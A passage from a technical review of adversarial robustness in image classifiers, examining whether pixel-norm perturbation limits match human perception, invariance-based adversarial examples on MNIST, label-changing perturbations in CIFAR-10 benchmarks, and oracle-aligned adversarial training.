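The L1 value for the macaw is probably a misprint for 49,559. For each photograph, the L1, L2 and L3 ratios all fit a comparison between changing every value and changing just one, so the macaw's L2 ratio of 95.7 implies an L1 ratio of about 49,560.

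No measure's ratio is close to 1, but the table can't show which kind of measure is best. If we replace a distance d with d² and the limit ε with ε², exactly the same images pass, but the ratio is squared, so L-infinity's 14 becomes 196.

This matters most for SSIM. If m and m′ are the average brightness of a window in the two images, the brightness part of the score is (2mm′ + C)/(m² + m′² + C), where C is a small constant. One minus this is (m − m′)²/(m² + m′² + C), which grows roughly with the square of a small change. The rest of the score behaves similarly, so 1 − SSIM is closer to a squared distance than to a distance. The square roots of the SSIM ratios are about 167, 239 and 109, which are somewhat worse than the L2 ratios. Without the square roots, SSIM looks more than a hundred times worse.

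The p-norms are easier to compare with one another because doubling a perturbation doubles all of them. L3 has the lowest ratio for the macaw and the cat, and L-infinity has the lowest for the panda. Sen and colleagues (2019) also found that L3 was the best approximation by another criterion, the spread of the distances after dividing by the size of the original image. Squaring a distance changes that result too. The best norm may also depend on the task. In *A Perceptually Based Comparison of Image Similarity Metrics*, people who judged images retrieved by L1 or L2 slightly but consistently preferred L1.

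The network features do badly because the PGD attack targeted this same network and moved its features a long way before people saw anything. Along the PGD direction, the just noticeable change to the macaw moved the features by a median of 13.6, compared with 1.8 for the scattered red dots. Metrics trained on human judgements also start from network features, but adjust them to fit what people report.

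Missing data also affect the ratios. The table leaves out about half of the answers for single-value changes, which came from people who gave up without noticing anything, even at the maximum of 128. For the panda, the whole-picture threshold of 9.5 and the L2 ratio of 142.6 imply a single-value threshold of about 35. If the true threshold is 128, the L2 ratio falls to about 38 and the L-infinity ratio rises to at least 32, since people noticed the fast gradient sign change at 4. Sen and colleagues made a second estimate that included the people who gave up and used the first quartile instead of the median, which gave ratios of 5.7 to 20.3 for L3 and 17.1 to 24.2 for L-infinity. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but both methods give ratios well above 1 for every measure.

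### Two errors at a radius of 8

Sen and colleagues give two cases in which the common L-infinity radius of 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, does not match what their participants noticed. In the cat photograph, participants did not notice a change to a central box of 8 by 12 pixels until it reached 35, whereas Inception V3 misclassified the cat as a lynx starting at 20. Changes of 20 to 34 can therefore fool the network without people noticing, but a radius of 8 excludes them. In the panda photograph, participants noticed the fast gradient sign change at 4, so a radius of 8 allows changes that people can see.

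No single radius works for both cases, because it would have to be at least 20 to include the cat attack and below 4 to exclude the visible panda changes.

At a distance of 8, the panda picture has a visible grain but still shows a panda, so the panda case is a problem only if perturbations have to be unnoticeable. The cat case is a problem even if perturbations only have to preserve the true label, because the animal in the picture is still a cat.

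The experiment also made changes unusually easy to notice. Participants saw the original first and could return to it at any time, whereas a person checking images for tampering may have no original to compare them with. Detection thresholds could therefore be higher in practice. Sen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that they used only three photographs. Three are enough to show that no p-norm fits perception exactly, because one clear counterexample would be sufficient, but they are much weaker evidence of how large the mismatch is for photographs in general.

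### Where the customary limits came from

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match perception. Half used them because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

Engstrom and colleagues explain the convention by the difficulty of defining visual similarity. Two images do look alike if they are close enough in some norm, so a sufficiently small radius is safe. But images can also look alike when they are far apart in that norm, as happens with rotations and shifts. Nor does this argument establish how small the radius must be, and the papers give little justification for the values they use. Jordan and colleagues call 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 typical, but don't explain where the numbers came from. Sen and colleagues cite earlier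 papers for the radius of 8.

Goodfellow's group justified their MNIST radius of 0.25 by noting that the shifted digits were still readable, but other perturbations of that size might still change which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues changed some digits by hand while staying within 0.3, which is only slightly larger.

### The case for keeping pixel norms

Researchers who defend pixel norms mostly accept these criticisms. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded setting highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but value its precision. If a defence is claimed to withstand L2 perturbations up to 1.5, anyone can try to refute the claim by looking for a smaller perturbation that defeats it. Without a stated limit, they argue, claims about a defence are often either impossible to refute or trivially false. A shared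 norm and radius also let researchers compare results from different groups.

Pixel norms also have a practical advantage, because gradient attacks work well within them. For rotations and shifts, Engstrom and colleagues found that 200 gradient steps lowered an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only to 62.69%, while searching a full grid of angles and shifts lowered it to 2.80%. The loss has many poor local maxima as the angle and shifts vary. A grid search was feasible because there were only three parameters, one angle and two shifts, but it wouldn't be for a transformation with thousands.

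Carlini and colleagues also argue that a model which fails against norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) similarly calls norm-bounded robustness a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. This is a good argument when the radius is small enough to preserve the true label. If changing each pixel by one grey level makes a model label a panda as a gibbon, the model has a real defect, regardless of which measure of similarity is best. The argument is weaker for larger radii, because a model that changes its answer on one of the hand-edited digits fails the minimal requirement even though it may have classified the digit correctly.

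A minimal requirement also leaves a great deal untested, as the 1.20% for the MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks shows. Failing the requirement does not always lead to a practical attack either. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the norm-bounded setting gives attackers too much power in one respect, because it lets them set every pixel exactly. Someone who can only put a sticker on an object in front of a camera can't do that. Gilmer and colleagues argue that even a norm that matched perception perfectly would lack a strong security motivation, because they found no real attack that depended on an indistinguishable change.

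In response to calls for a better measure, Mangal and colleagues say that semantic similarity cannot be formalised. Tramèr and colleagues' proof about aligned distances partly supports this, but it doesn't rule out a measure that makes fewer errors than pixel norms do. Any replacement would need to be precise enough for attackers to search within its limits and for different groups to compare their results.

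## Can a model be provably robust and still wrong?

Attacks within a distance limit search for changes that fool a model but not a person. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) instead looked for changes that turn an image into something else while the model's outputs stay the same.

Jacobsen and colleagues used a network that can run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. One number per class serves as a logit, and the logits alone determine the label. They combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another, then ran the network in reverse to produce the image with this combination. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as standard ones,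 with an error of 29.5% compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet-18. A gradient-based version of the attack also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the cross-entropy loss, which encourages a network to find enough evidence to predict the label but not to use the rest. To test this, they added one pixel to every MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the class, and left it out at test time. The reversible network made no errors on the training digits but misclassified 57% of the test digits, which were still legible. They then added a second classifier to predict the label from the outputs not used as logits, and trained the network to make that classifier fail, which pushes information about the class into the logits. The error fell to 35%, still very high for MNIST.

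These changes had no size limit, so the experiments did not show whether such errors also occur within the radius of an ordinary robustness test.

### One blind spot, two kinds of error

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) took up this question in a workshop paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. One of their examples uses two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A point's true label is the sphere it lies on, so it depends only on the point's distance from the centre. The classifier computes this distance from only 490 of the coordinates. It is almost perfect on randomly drawn points, because the ten omitted coordinates usually contribute very little to the distance.

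A typical point on the inner sphere has a length of about 0.99 in the 490 visible coordinates and 0.14 in the ten hidden ones. The classifier outputs "inner" when the visible length is below about 1.14. If an attacker raises the hidden length to 0.84, the point moves to the outer sphere, since √(0.99² + 0.84²) ≈ 1.3. The visible length is still 0.99, so the classifier still outputs "inner". This is an invariance error at an L2 distance of 0.7.

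On the outer sphere, the typical visible length is 1.29. An attacker can shrink the visible part to just under 1.14 and lengthen the hidden part to compensate. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the model's answer changes to "inner", which is a sensitivity error. Both errors come from the same ten missing coordinates, but a test that looks only for changed answers finds only the sensitivity error.

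Their other example is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5, and the classifier is very robust under L-infinity. Suppose someone takes a white 1 on a black background and draws the missing strokes of a 4 at a brightness of 0.4. People can see a 4, but rounding deletes the new strokes and the classifier receives the original 1.

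### Making a new digit

The same five researchers, with Tramèr as first author, published the full experiment in 2020. People's labels are expensive, so Tramèr and colleagues made one set of altered digits and used it to test every model. Their L0 attack works as follows:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
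2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. Keep the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the published example, this is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the 8 and the aligned 3 differ by more than 0.5, and group the marked pixels into clusters.
4. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight candidates, including the unaltered 8.
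5. Score each candidate with an image generator trained on digits, which estimates how plausible it is as a member of its new class. Keep the best one.

The last three steps trim changes that don't affect which digit people see. In the example, only one of the three clusters was needed to make a 3. Trimming halves the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful images differ from their originals in about 26 of 784 pixels. The generator is a neural network, but the attack doesn't use any of the classifiers being tested.

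The L-infinity attack needs no clusters, because each pixel has its own limit. It chooses a suitable target class (a 7 or a 4 for an original 1), aligns a training image of that class with the original, and shifts every pixel's value towards that image by up to 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an editor that enforced the limit.

### What 40 people saw

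Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. They agreed unanimously on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. The published success rate of the automated L0 attack is 55%, compared with 21% for the automated L-infinity attack at 0.3 and 37% at 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues' L0 counts don't fit their rule that 70% of the panel must agree on a new digit. They report 55 images with an agreed new label, 34 with the original label and 18 with no agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 images. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) had reported 48, 34 and 18 for the same attack, and only 14 successes for L-infinity at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues' figures of 55% for L0 and 21% for L-infinity therefore probably include every image for which a new digit was the most common answer, even without 70% agreement. Both papers used that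 looser rule to choose the images for testing models.

The stricter counts make the automated attacks look weaker, but they still show that a radius of 0.3 is too large for some MNIST digits.

### How often the models agreed with people

In the next table, the first column of results shows robust accuracy in the usual sense, measured against the original labels under a PGD attack with an L-infinity radius of 0.3. The other columns show how often the model gave the new label on edited inputs that people had relabelled.

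| Model | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | L0 edits | L-infinity edits, 0.3 | L-infinity edits, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| L0 Sparse | 8% | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| ABS | 8% | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Trained against L-infinity attacks, 0.3 | 92% | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained against L2 attacks, 2 | 1% | 27% | 5% | 19% |

L0 Sparse uses a sparse Fourier transform. ABS stands for analysis by synthesis, and Binary-ABS is a version that rounds pixels to black or white. On unaltered digits, all six models agreed with people 99% of the time.

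The undefended network agreed with people most often on every kind of edit, and the two models with the highest robust accuracy agreed with people on none of the L-infinity edits at 0.3. Binary-ABS had a reported robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4 but agreed with people on only 8% of the relabelled edits at that radius. Most models agreed with people less often at 0.3 than at 0.4 because the table includes only edits that changed what people saw, and among those, a smaller edit is less likely to change a model's answer.

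This comparison depends heavily on the choice of undefended network. In the workshop version, the baseline agreed with people on 54% of the L0 edits and none of the L-infinity ones. ABS and the network trained against L-infinity attacks did slightly better than that baseline on L0 edits, and it had no advantage on L-infinity edits. The samples are also small. The newer baseline's 33% at 0.3 is seven of the 21 relabelled edits.

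A second experiment is more convincing because it keeps the architecture fixed. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against L-infinity attacks with radii from 0 to 0.4, and the networks agreed with people less as the radius grew. Even a network trained at about 0.1 was worse at recognising the new digits than an undefended one. Training can also do harm at radii where it gives almost no protection. A network trained at 0.2 had a robust accuracy of only 6% against PGD at 0.3, but was still less responsive to real changes of digit at 0.3 and beyond.

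Robust training doesn't make every part of a network less responsive, though. Tramèr and colleagues cite work showing that images of different classes with nearly the same logits are hard to find for adversarially trained networks, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues found such pairs easily for ordinary ones. The results are compatible because logits can change a lot without changing which one is highest.

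### A guarantee of 87%

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a training method that combines interval bounds with tighter linear ones. For the largest MNIST networks at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, certified accuracy was at least 87% in each of the three training settings. The same networks had an error of 9.5 to 10.4% under a 200-step PGD attack. Their true robust accuracy, measured against the original labels as is usual, therefore lay between 87% and 90.5%.

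Tramèr and colleagues ran a pretrained model from this work on their edits at 0.4. It gave the original test label on 96 of the 100 automated edits, but agreed with people on only 63% of them (their introduction says 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 hand-made edits.

The certified model agrees with people on 63% of the automated edits and 12% of the hand-made ones. The second figure is close to the 10% that random guessing among ten digits would achieve, but the model isn't guessing. A model that repeated the original label every time would get the same two results, because people relabelled 37% of the automated edits and 88% of the hand-made ones.

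Nothing here contradicts the proof. For a certified image x with test label y, it establishes that

f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ 0.4.

The model is right throughout the ball only if O(x′) = y also holds for every x′ in it, and the edits show that this condition fails for many digits. A stronger proof or a larger certified radius would not change that.

If certificates cover 87% of the 50 originals behind the hand-made edits, as they do for the whole test set, then at least 37 of these edits changed the true label of a certified image, and the model is certain to be wrong on all of them. Its robust accuracy at 0.4, measured against the true label of each altered image, would then be about a quarter at most. Fifty images are too few to give a precise figure, but enough to rule out anything close to 87%.

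### Why such a model scores well

These networks misclassified only 2 to 3% of ordinary digits, even though a model that ignores changes from one digit to another ought to make mistakes on ordinary digits too. Tramèr and colleagues explain this in two steps.

The first concerns the training data. Yang and colleagues found that no two MNIST training images of different classes lie within 0.4 of each other. The digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, so the altered digits that would expose the problem might never occur in such a dataset, however large.

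The second step explains why the model also does well on new test images. The model must be using some feature that predicts the label in the dataset and resists large perturbations, but doesn't determine the true label. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust. One possible example is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In general, this number presumably has little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in MNIST, and L-infinity noise of 0.4 doesn't change it much.

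They make the idea exact with an artificial task. Let z be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input contains the following features:

- x₁ = z/2. The true label is the sign of x₁.
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise.
- d further features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k.

In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the true label only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless. Collecting a clean dataset removes unusual inputs, which corresponds to lowering k to just above 1 in this task. With k = 1.02, x₂ matches the true label 99% of the time.

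We can compare two classifiers on this data with an L-infinity radius of 0.6. The first uses the sign of x₁ and is always right. But x₁ is either 0.5 or −0.5, so an attacker can flip its sign, and the classifier's robust accuracy under the usual definition is zero. The second uses the sign of x₂, which is either 1 or −1. A change of 0.6 can't flip that sign, so this classifier's robust accuracy is 99%. Training for robustness at this radius therefore strongly favours the second classifier.

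The first classifier fails only because the usual score counts its correct changes of answer as errors. At a radius of 0.4, x₁ can no longer change sign, so the first classifier gets a perfect score and the ranking reverses. The choice of radius alone determines whether training favours the right feature.

Tramèr and colleagues also use the same task to explain sensitivity errors. They add a little label noise and argue that the most accurate classifier will then rely on the d weak features, which tiny changes can shift together. This argument fails for the task as they define it, because the noise flips labels at random regardless of the features. x₁ therefore remains the best predictor, and a classifier gains nothing by adding the weak features. Their account of overly robust features doesn't depend on this argument.

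### What data augmentation repaired

In the artificial task, the remedy is to randomise x₂ and the weak features during training, so that only x₁ predicts the label. For images, the equivalent is data augmentation, or training on altered copies that keep their labels. Tramèr and colleagues drew ten random combinations of small rotations and shifts for each MNIST image, ran PGD from each one, and trained on the most damaging result.

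This made it harder for a network to achieve high robust accuracy at large radii, as it should, because high accuracy there requires wrong answers on digits that have really changed. Networks trained this way also agreed with people more often on the relabelled edits at 0.4, but those trained with a large radius still agreed less often than an undefended network.

The improvement may also be specific to this attack, because the attack makes its edits from training digits that it rotates and shifts much as augmentation does. The networks might show less improvement on edits made by other means. Augmentation also requires people to know in advance which changes preserve the label, so it relies indirectly on the oracle.

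### Is this only a problem for MNIST?

MNIST is an odd dataset to draw general conclusions from, as Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) acknowledge. Its pixels are almost binary and its classes are far apart. They chose it because it was the only image task on which models had achieved strong robustness at large radii, and many researchers considered it close to solved.

A radius of 0.4 is also extreme, since it lets an attacker reduce the contrast between a white stroke and a black background from 1 to 0.2. Hand-made edits succeeded 88% of the time at this radius, but only 26% of the time at 0.3. But 0.3 is the more common radius for MNIST, and getting a quarter of the assumed labels wrong is still serious.

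For photographs, the evidence consists of illustrative examples. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) removed a tennis ball from an ImageNet picture, leaving a strawberry, with an L2 change of 23.2. A slightly larger change of 24.3, spread over the same picture, was nearly invisible. They admit that the example is ambiguous because the photograph contains two objects. The distance is also more than 20 times the largest ImageNet radius that Hu and colleagues certified, so nobody had a model that was robust to changes that large. The general point is still sound because a small object occupies few pixels, so a modest L2 change can erase it.

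Under L-infinity, the examples use radii closer to those used in practice. Tramèr and colleagues cite a perturbation of 16/255 that makes a picture of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is another ImageNet class. For CIFAR-10, they mention two defences that aimed for robustness at a radius of 32/255, although earlier work had shown that changes of that size can turn one class into another. These examples show that a true label can change within such a radius, but not how often this happens or how often a robust model misses the change. None of them uses a radius as small as the 8/255 that is usual for CIFAR-10.

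The objection therefore limits the result but doesn't refute it. We can't infer much about photographs from the size of the effect on MNIST, but the cause isn't specific to digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the problem hadn't appeared with photographs mainly because classifiers for them weren't robust enough.

### Training on the altered digits

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested an obvious remedy by adding automated edits to the training data of a small MNIST network with the same architecture as Mądry's. They then measured how often the network agreed with people on Tramèr and colleagues' hand-made edits. The algorithm's own labels for the automated edits were unreliable, so ten people labelled 500 of the edits, and the most common answer became the label.

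| Training | Unaltered digits | Under PGD at 0.3 | Hand-made edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Against PGD | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against PGD, then on edits with the algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Against PGD, then on edits with people's labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| On both at once, with people's labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows confirm the main finding with a separately trained network. Adversarial training lowered agreement with people by 22 percentage points. Further training on the edits alone recovered part of this loss but undid much of the protection against PGD. Training on both kinds of image gave the best compromise, although on each test it scored below the better of the two specialised networks.

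The benefit depends on which attacks one expects. If half are PGD attacks and half are edits, Rauter and colleagues' combined network scores 75% on average and the network trained only against PGD scores 73.4%, so the gain is small. Their training was also unstable. At one point during the run, the combined network reached 87% against PGD and 76% on the edits. This suggests that better results are possible, but choosing a good point after seeing the scores overstates a method's performance. They used one dataset, one network and 500 edits from a single algorithm, and they call for tests on other datasets and larger networks.

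The experiment also shows that the remedy needed labels from people. Training on the edits with the algorithm's labels sharply reduced agreement with people, to 28%.

### Perturbations with a minimum size

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied much larger changes. Unlike the usual attack, his keeps the L2 size of the change above a limit and tries to preserve the label. Each step lowers the loss for the original class, and the attack moves the altered image away from the original whenever the two are too close.

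A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 kept its original label on essentially every image, with confidence near 1, even at an L2 distance of 16 from the original image. Borji counted only images that kept their label, so the model scores 100% by construction, but the attack almost never failed. Five people labelled some of the same images in a pilot study.

| Minimum L2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
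|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People gave the original label | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People answered "cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |

Each column for altered images rests on only 12 to 23 answers, so the percentages are imprecise, but the decline is large enough to be believable. Random noise of the same length affected people similarly, with 5% still giving the original label at a distance of 16.

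Most of these images have become unrecognisable rather than turned into a different object, so their true label is ⊥ and they don't count as invariance adversarial examples under Tramèr and colleagues' definition. The result is still troubling because the model is confident in its predictions on them. Methods that flag unusual inputs by the model's low confidence caught none of the images. A method that measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of ordinary images caught all of them at first, but it caught none once Borji added that distance to the attack's objective.

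Adversarial training didn't help. A network with 45% accuracy under PGD was just as vulnerable to this attack as an undefended one, and across several defences the correlation between ordinary robustness and resistance to the attack was about −0.02. Borji concludes that the two weaknesses are unrelated. His data aren't enough to tell, because the attack succeeded almost every time on every model, leaving hardly any variation to correlate. He also couldn't have detected the harm that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST, since the undefended network was already failing on almost every image.

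## How do label-changing perturbations distort benchmarks and training?

On MNIST, people relabelled about a quarter of the hand-edited digits at a radius of 0.3. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is about a tenth of that, and many researchers treat changes of this size as imperceptible. If some of these changes alter what an image shows, the usual score counts the wrong answer as correct. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how often this happens by looking at the attacked images their best CIFAR-10 model got wrong.

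### A predicted limit near 90%

They came to the question through scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and the amount of training data. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack to

L = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E.

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more data reduces the second, but neither affects E, so E is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. For perfectly realistic images, E is 0.48.

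Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their results to convert loss, L, into accuracy: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496L. A loss of 0.48 gives 89.8%, so they claim that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching this level by scaling alone would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their best model, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images, took a little over 10^21 operations and reached 73.71% under AutoAttack.

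The 90% figure is uncertain. A second formula fitted to the same kind of data has an E of 0.52, which the same line converts to 87%. With images from one of the best generators actually available to the study, E is 0.56 and the limit is 84%. All three limits are extrapolations far beyond any model trained in the study. The formula also can't explain why a limit exists. The limit might come from the networks or the training method, or the attacked images might no longer match their labels.

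### Relabelling the failures

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best model got wrong. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the unattacked versions of the same images.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. They divided the invalid images into two kinds:

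- In a deceptive image, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model. These were 39% of the invalid images, or about 284. In published examples, a cat has acquired the features of a bird, and a horse those of a dog.
- In an ambiguous image, people could find no clear object. These were the other 443 or so.

In the terms used earlier, a deceptive image has moved to another class and an ambiguous one has the label ⊥. The model's answer on a deceptive image matches what most people said, so it is hard to call it an error. (A mistake in the dataset's own label would produce the same pattern, so a few of these images may have been mislabelled from the start.)

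Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark. The model gets 7,371 test images right, which is 73.71% of all 10,000 and 79.49% of the 9,273 valid ones. Alternatively, we could count the model as right on the 284 deceptive images and remove only the ambiguous ones, which gives 7,655 out of 9,557, or 80.1%.

Either correction can only raise the score, because the team looked for invalid images only among the model's failures. Some of the 7,371 images counted as successes may also have changed in content while the model kept its old answer. Those would be invariance errors, which the study could not have found. The list of invalid images also applies to only one model, because AutoAttack would produce different images against another network. A fair comparison between two models on valid images therefore needs a new round of human labelling for each.

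Most of the model's failures remain failures after the correction. Of the images that fooled it, 72% still counted as valid, meaning that at least one labeller confidently gave the original label or two of the four gave it. This test is lenient, since an image passes even if one person confidently gives the original label and two others confidently give another. But people labelled the valid images correctly 83% of the time on average, so few of those images were unreadable.

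### How much of the human error does the attack cause?

The study's best-known figure is an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% on attacked images, very close to the limit from the scaling law. On average, the three people were right on 1,675 of the 2,629 images, or 63.7%. The estimate also counts as correct the 7,371 images that the model got right, which nobody looked at, bringing the total to 9,046 out of 10,000.

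This calculation assumes people would label all 7,371 of those images correctly. Each 1% they got wrong would lower the estimate by 0.74 points. The estimate also doesn't measure human robustness, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, because the attack targeted the network rather than people.

A larger problem is that people also misclassified some of the unattacked versions. The model's accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%, so it had misclassified about 632 of the 2,629 before any attack. Images that a good classifier gets wrong are often hard for people too, so the human error of 9.54% reflects both the attack and the difficulty of the images.

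The published average accuracy was "25% lower" on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, which could mean 25 percentage points or a quarter of the clean accuracy.

| | If 25 points lower | If a quarter lower |
|---|---|---|
| Right on attacked versions | 1,675 | 1,675 |
| Right on clean versions | 2,332 | 2,233 |
| Wrong even on clean versions | 297 | 396 |
| Extra errors on attacked versions | 657 | 558 |

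The attack adds 558 to 657 errors to the 297 to 396 that people made anyway. It therefore accounts for 5.6 to 6.6 points of the 9.54-point gap, or roughly 60 to 70%. The order of the tasks adds some uncertainty, because everyone saw the attacked versions first, and a person who had mistaken a horse for a dog might have been more or less likely to recognise it in the unattacked version.

The estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels is too high. The study's count of invalid images is 7.3% of the test set, including images that people couldn't read before the attack. A better estimate of the share that the attack made invalid is about 6%, based on the judgements of three colleagues who knew the dataset. The close match between 90.46% and the limit from the scaling law is also partly a coincidence, because a limit caused only by images that the attack made invalid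 should be nearer 94%.

Still, 6% is far from negligible for a radius that was supposed to preserve every label.

### Scores in 2026

The leading scores have moved little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at this radius, the newest from 2024. The most robust has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. It has the same design as Bartoldson's model, with an addition from *MeanSparse* (2024), a method applied after training that suppresses small deviations of a model's internal features from their averages. Another paper, from a month before *VanillaBench*, still ranked Bartoldson's unmodified model first. On a network with the same clean accuracy as Bartoldson's, *MeanSparse* raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 76.36% to 78.21%, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

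A different architecture, the vision transformer, has reached about the same level. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images. They claim an improvement of 3.9 points over an older record of 71.07%, but the gain over Bartoldson's model is 1.3 points.

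The 284 deceptive images are worth 2.8 points on the leaderboard, more than the 1.6-point improvement from 73.71% to 75.28%. A model could therefore gain 1.6 points just by giving the old label to images that people would relabel. There is no evidence that any of the newer models did so, but ruling it out would require looking at the images they got right and wrong. Invalid images are too few to explain gaps of ten or twenty points.

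### Enforcing the old label in training

A benchmark only records a wrong label, but adversarial training teaches it, because each attacked image carries the label of its original.

Suppose an attack turns a picture of a frog into one that people would call a deer, but the training label is still "frog". If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "deer" and 0.1 to "frog", its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3. If it assigns 0.9 to "frog", the loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.1. Training on this image therefore pushes the network away from the correct answer. It also conflicts with training on ordinary photographs, from which the network learns that such features indicate a deer.

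The conflict probably gets worse as training succeeds, because attacks on robust networks tend to change the features that people use. Bartoldson and colleagues found an example among their training attacks, which are weaker than AutoAttack. After ten PGD steps, an image of a horse looked like a cross between a horse and a dog, and the network would have been trained to call it a horse. They suggest removing such images during training as well, but they didn't count them or test whether removing them helps.

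Larger radii make the effect easier to study. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks by four existing methods at radii of 8/255 and 16/255. With all four methods, accuracy on unaltered images was lower at 16/255.

| Method | Training radius | Unaltered | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
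| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 15.8% |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.4% | 19.3% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.3% | 35.1% | 10.1% |
| AWP | 8/255 | 80.5% | 49.9% | 19.7% |
| AWP | 16/255 | 71.6% | 40.6% | 15.9% |
| Friendly training | 8/255 | 84.4% | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Friendly training | 16/255 | 75.3% | 47.3% | 22.9% |

TRADES trains the network to give the same output on an attacked image as on the original, and AWP adds small harmful changes to the network's weights during training. Friendly training stops some attacks early.

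Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to conflicting labels. That is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because with TRADES and AWP, training at 16/255 made the networks worse even against attacks at 16/255, where wrong labels ought to raise the score. Earlier work they cite found that the loss levels off very early when the radius is large, so the networks may have stopped learning.

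The conflict also doesn't explain most of the clean accuracy that robust models lose at the usual radius. For 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel could find the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same architecture, and the robust models were 7.9 points less accurate on average. Nobody has measured how much of this gap comes from training images with outdated labels.

### Oracle-aligned adversarial training

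Addepalli and colleagues wanted networks to resist changes of up to 16/255 without having to ignore real changes of content. They divide the ball around an image x into two sets:

- The oracle-invariant set contains every image x′ in the ball with O(x′) = O(x).
- The oracle-sensitive set contains every image x′ in the ball with O(x′) ≠ O(x).

These sets depend only on the image, the radius and the oracle, unlike Tramèr and colleagues' sensitivity and invariance adversarial examples. The ideal classifier keeps its answer for the original image on the first set and matches the oracle on the second. No requirement applies to images that nobody could label.

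Addepalli and colleagues avoid asking people about every training image by using two attacks, one designed to change the label a person would give the image and one designed to preserve it.

To generate oracle-sensitive images, they run an ordinary gradient attack at a large radius against the network they are training, and use the network's own prediction in place of the oracle's.

For oracle-invariant images, they change what the attack maximises to

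(cross-entropy loss) − λ · LPIPS(x, x′).

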